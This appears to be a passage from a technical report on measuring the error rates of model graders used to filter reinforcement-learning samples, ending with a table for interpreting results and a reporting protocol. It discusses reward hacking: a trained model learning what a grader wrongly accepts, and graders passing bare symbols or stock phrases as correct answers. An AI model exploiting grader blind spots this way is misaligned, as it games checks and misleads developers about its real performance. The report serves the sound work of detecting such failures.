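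Executable tests come closest to a trusted label. Plesner and colleagues used them to track the precision of their model graders throughout reinforcement learning, but noted that passing a finite set of tests does not prove a program correct. The tests that check the finished run must also differ in kind from those that filtered the samples. If the filter used twenty tests with small positive numbers, twenty more like them will miss the same overflow error. The developer should also not use the checking tests to choose between rounds.

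If the grader rejects all of 100 planted copies of a fault, it probably accepts that fault less than 3% of the time. The planted answers should include some with no content. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3-70B graded single symbols or stock opening phrases as correct answers 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. Planted faults give little information about the overall FPR, since natural mistakes can be much harder to spot than artificial ones. The planted answers should also include correct samples, because otherwise a grader that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

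Tasks with known answers test the model on its own natural mistakes, but the model may have seen the answers before. In reinforcement learning, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a popular mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. Using problems published after the model's training data ends avoids this risk.

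A second grader gives a lower bound on error. If two graders disagree on 12% of samples, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 12%. The disagreement rate doesn't limit how many mistakes they share, and even graders from different families share many. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how to combine several imperfect labellers without any trusted labels, but the method requires their errors to be independent after accounting for recorded features such as text length. A developer can do little to check that assumption without trusted labels.

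For code, held-out tests and planted faults work well together, because the tests check real samples and the planted faults check the grader. For open-ended writing, where tests are impossible, even a few human labels are useful. Fifty correct samples in a row only bound the error rate at 6%, but the person labelling them may notice a fault that nobody planted, which the other substitutes cannot do.

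### Reading the results together

No single measurement shows whether a run worked, so the next table combines four, all taken on the same held-out prompts. The first three columns compare the trained model with the starting model. Variety means pass@k at a large k. The last measurement is the filtered model's trusted accuracy minus that of the matched random control.

| Pass rate | Trusted accuracy | Variety | Gap to control | Likely explanation |
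|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Steady | Positive | The filter helped, and another round may help too |
| Up | Up | Steady | None | Training on the model's own samples caused the gain, and the grader added little |
| Up | Up | Down | Positive | The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, so another round is riskier |
| Up | Flat or down | Any | None or negative | The model is learning what the grader wrongly accepts, so search the accepted samples for a blind spot |
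| Flat | Up | Steady | Positive | The grader may be rejecting correct answers in a new form, so label more rejections |
| Down | Down | Any | Positive | The training recipe did harm and the filter recovered part of the loss, so fix the recipe first |

A change in the grader's TPR or FPR can explain the apparent contradiction in the fifth row. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the pass rate should rise from 54% to 66% as accuracy rises from 40% to 60%. If it stays at 54%, the TPR may have fallen to 0.7, or the FPR may have fallen to zero, which would be an improvement. Labels from both groups can distinguish the two cases.

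These readings are tentative, because chance can produce any of these patterns. With 200 labels for each model, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is about 10 points, so accuracy that looks flat could have risen or fallen substantially. Labelling examples where the two models' answers differ narrows the margin, and repeating the training run shows how much of the remaining difference is due to chance variation between runs.

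### What to report

Gupta and Joshi end their October 2026 survey with a reporting protocol for reinforcement learning. The next table gives the protocol in this report's terms.

| Theme | Items to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Identity and version; how it extracts answers and what forms it covers; whether it judges whole answers or parts; any cap on output length; separately, the grader used for evaluation |
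| Grader errors | FPR and FNR, or TPR − FPR with an interval, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or patterned; results of adversarial probes; the share of invalid responses |
| Training | True reward beside the grader's reward; final and best checkpoints; pass@k beside pass@1; variation between seeds; no reliance on entropy (the spread of the output distribution) as a sign of health |
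| Evaluation | More than one model family; baselines that reward at random or for format alone; problems newer than the model and a check for memorisation; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without an answer key | Accuracy of the rewards themselves, as well as of the majority answers or other stand-ins for a key |
| Data and release | Audited reference answers; any samples from another model filtered on true correctness; verdicts and code |

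Most items apply to a filter without change. The matched control replaces the random-reward baseline, and developers should also report the filter's acceptance rule, the number of draws per prompt, and the pass rate and precision by difficulty. Fiedler adds that developers who report an accuracy from a model grader should state whether they corrected it, by which method, and whether the labels came from the model under evaluation. When TPR − FPR is low, he advises weakening the claim instead of choosing whichever estimate looks best.
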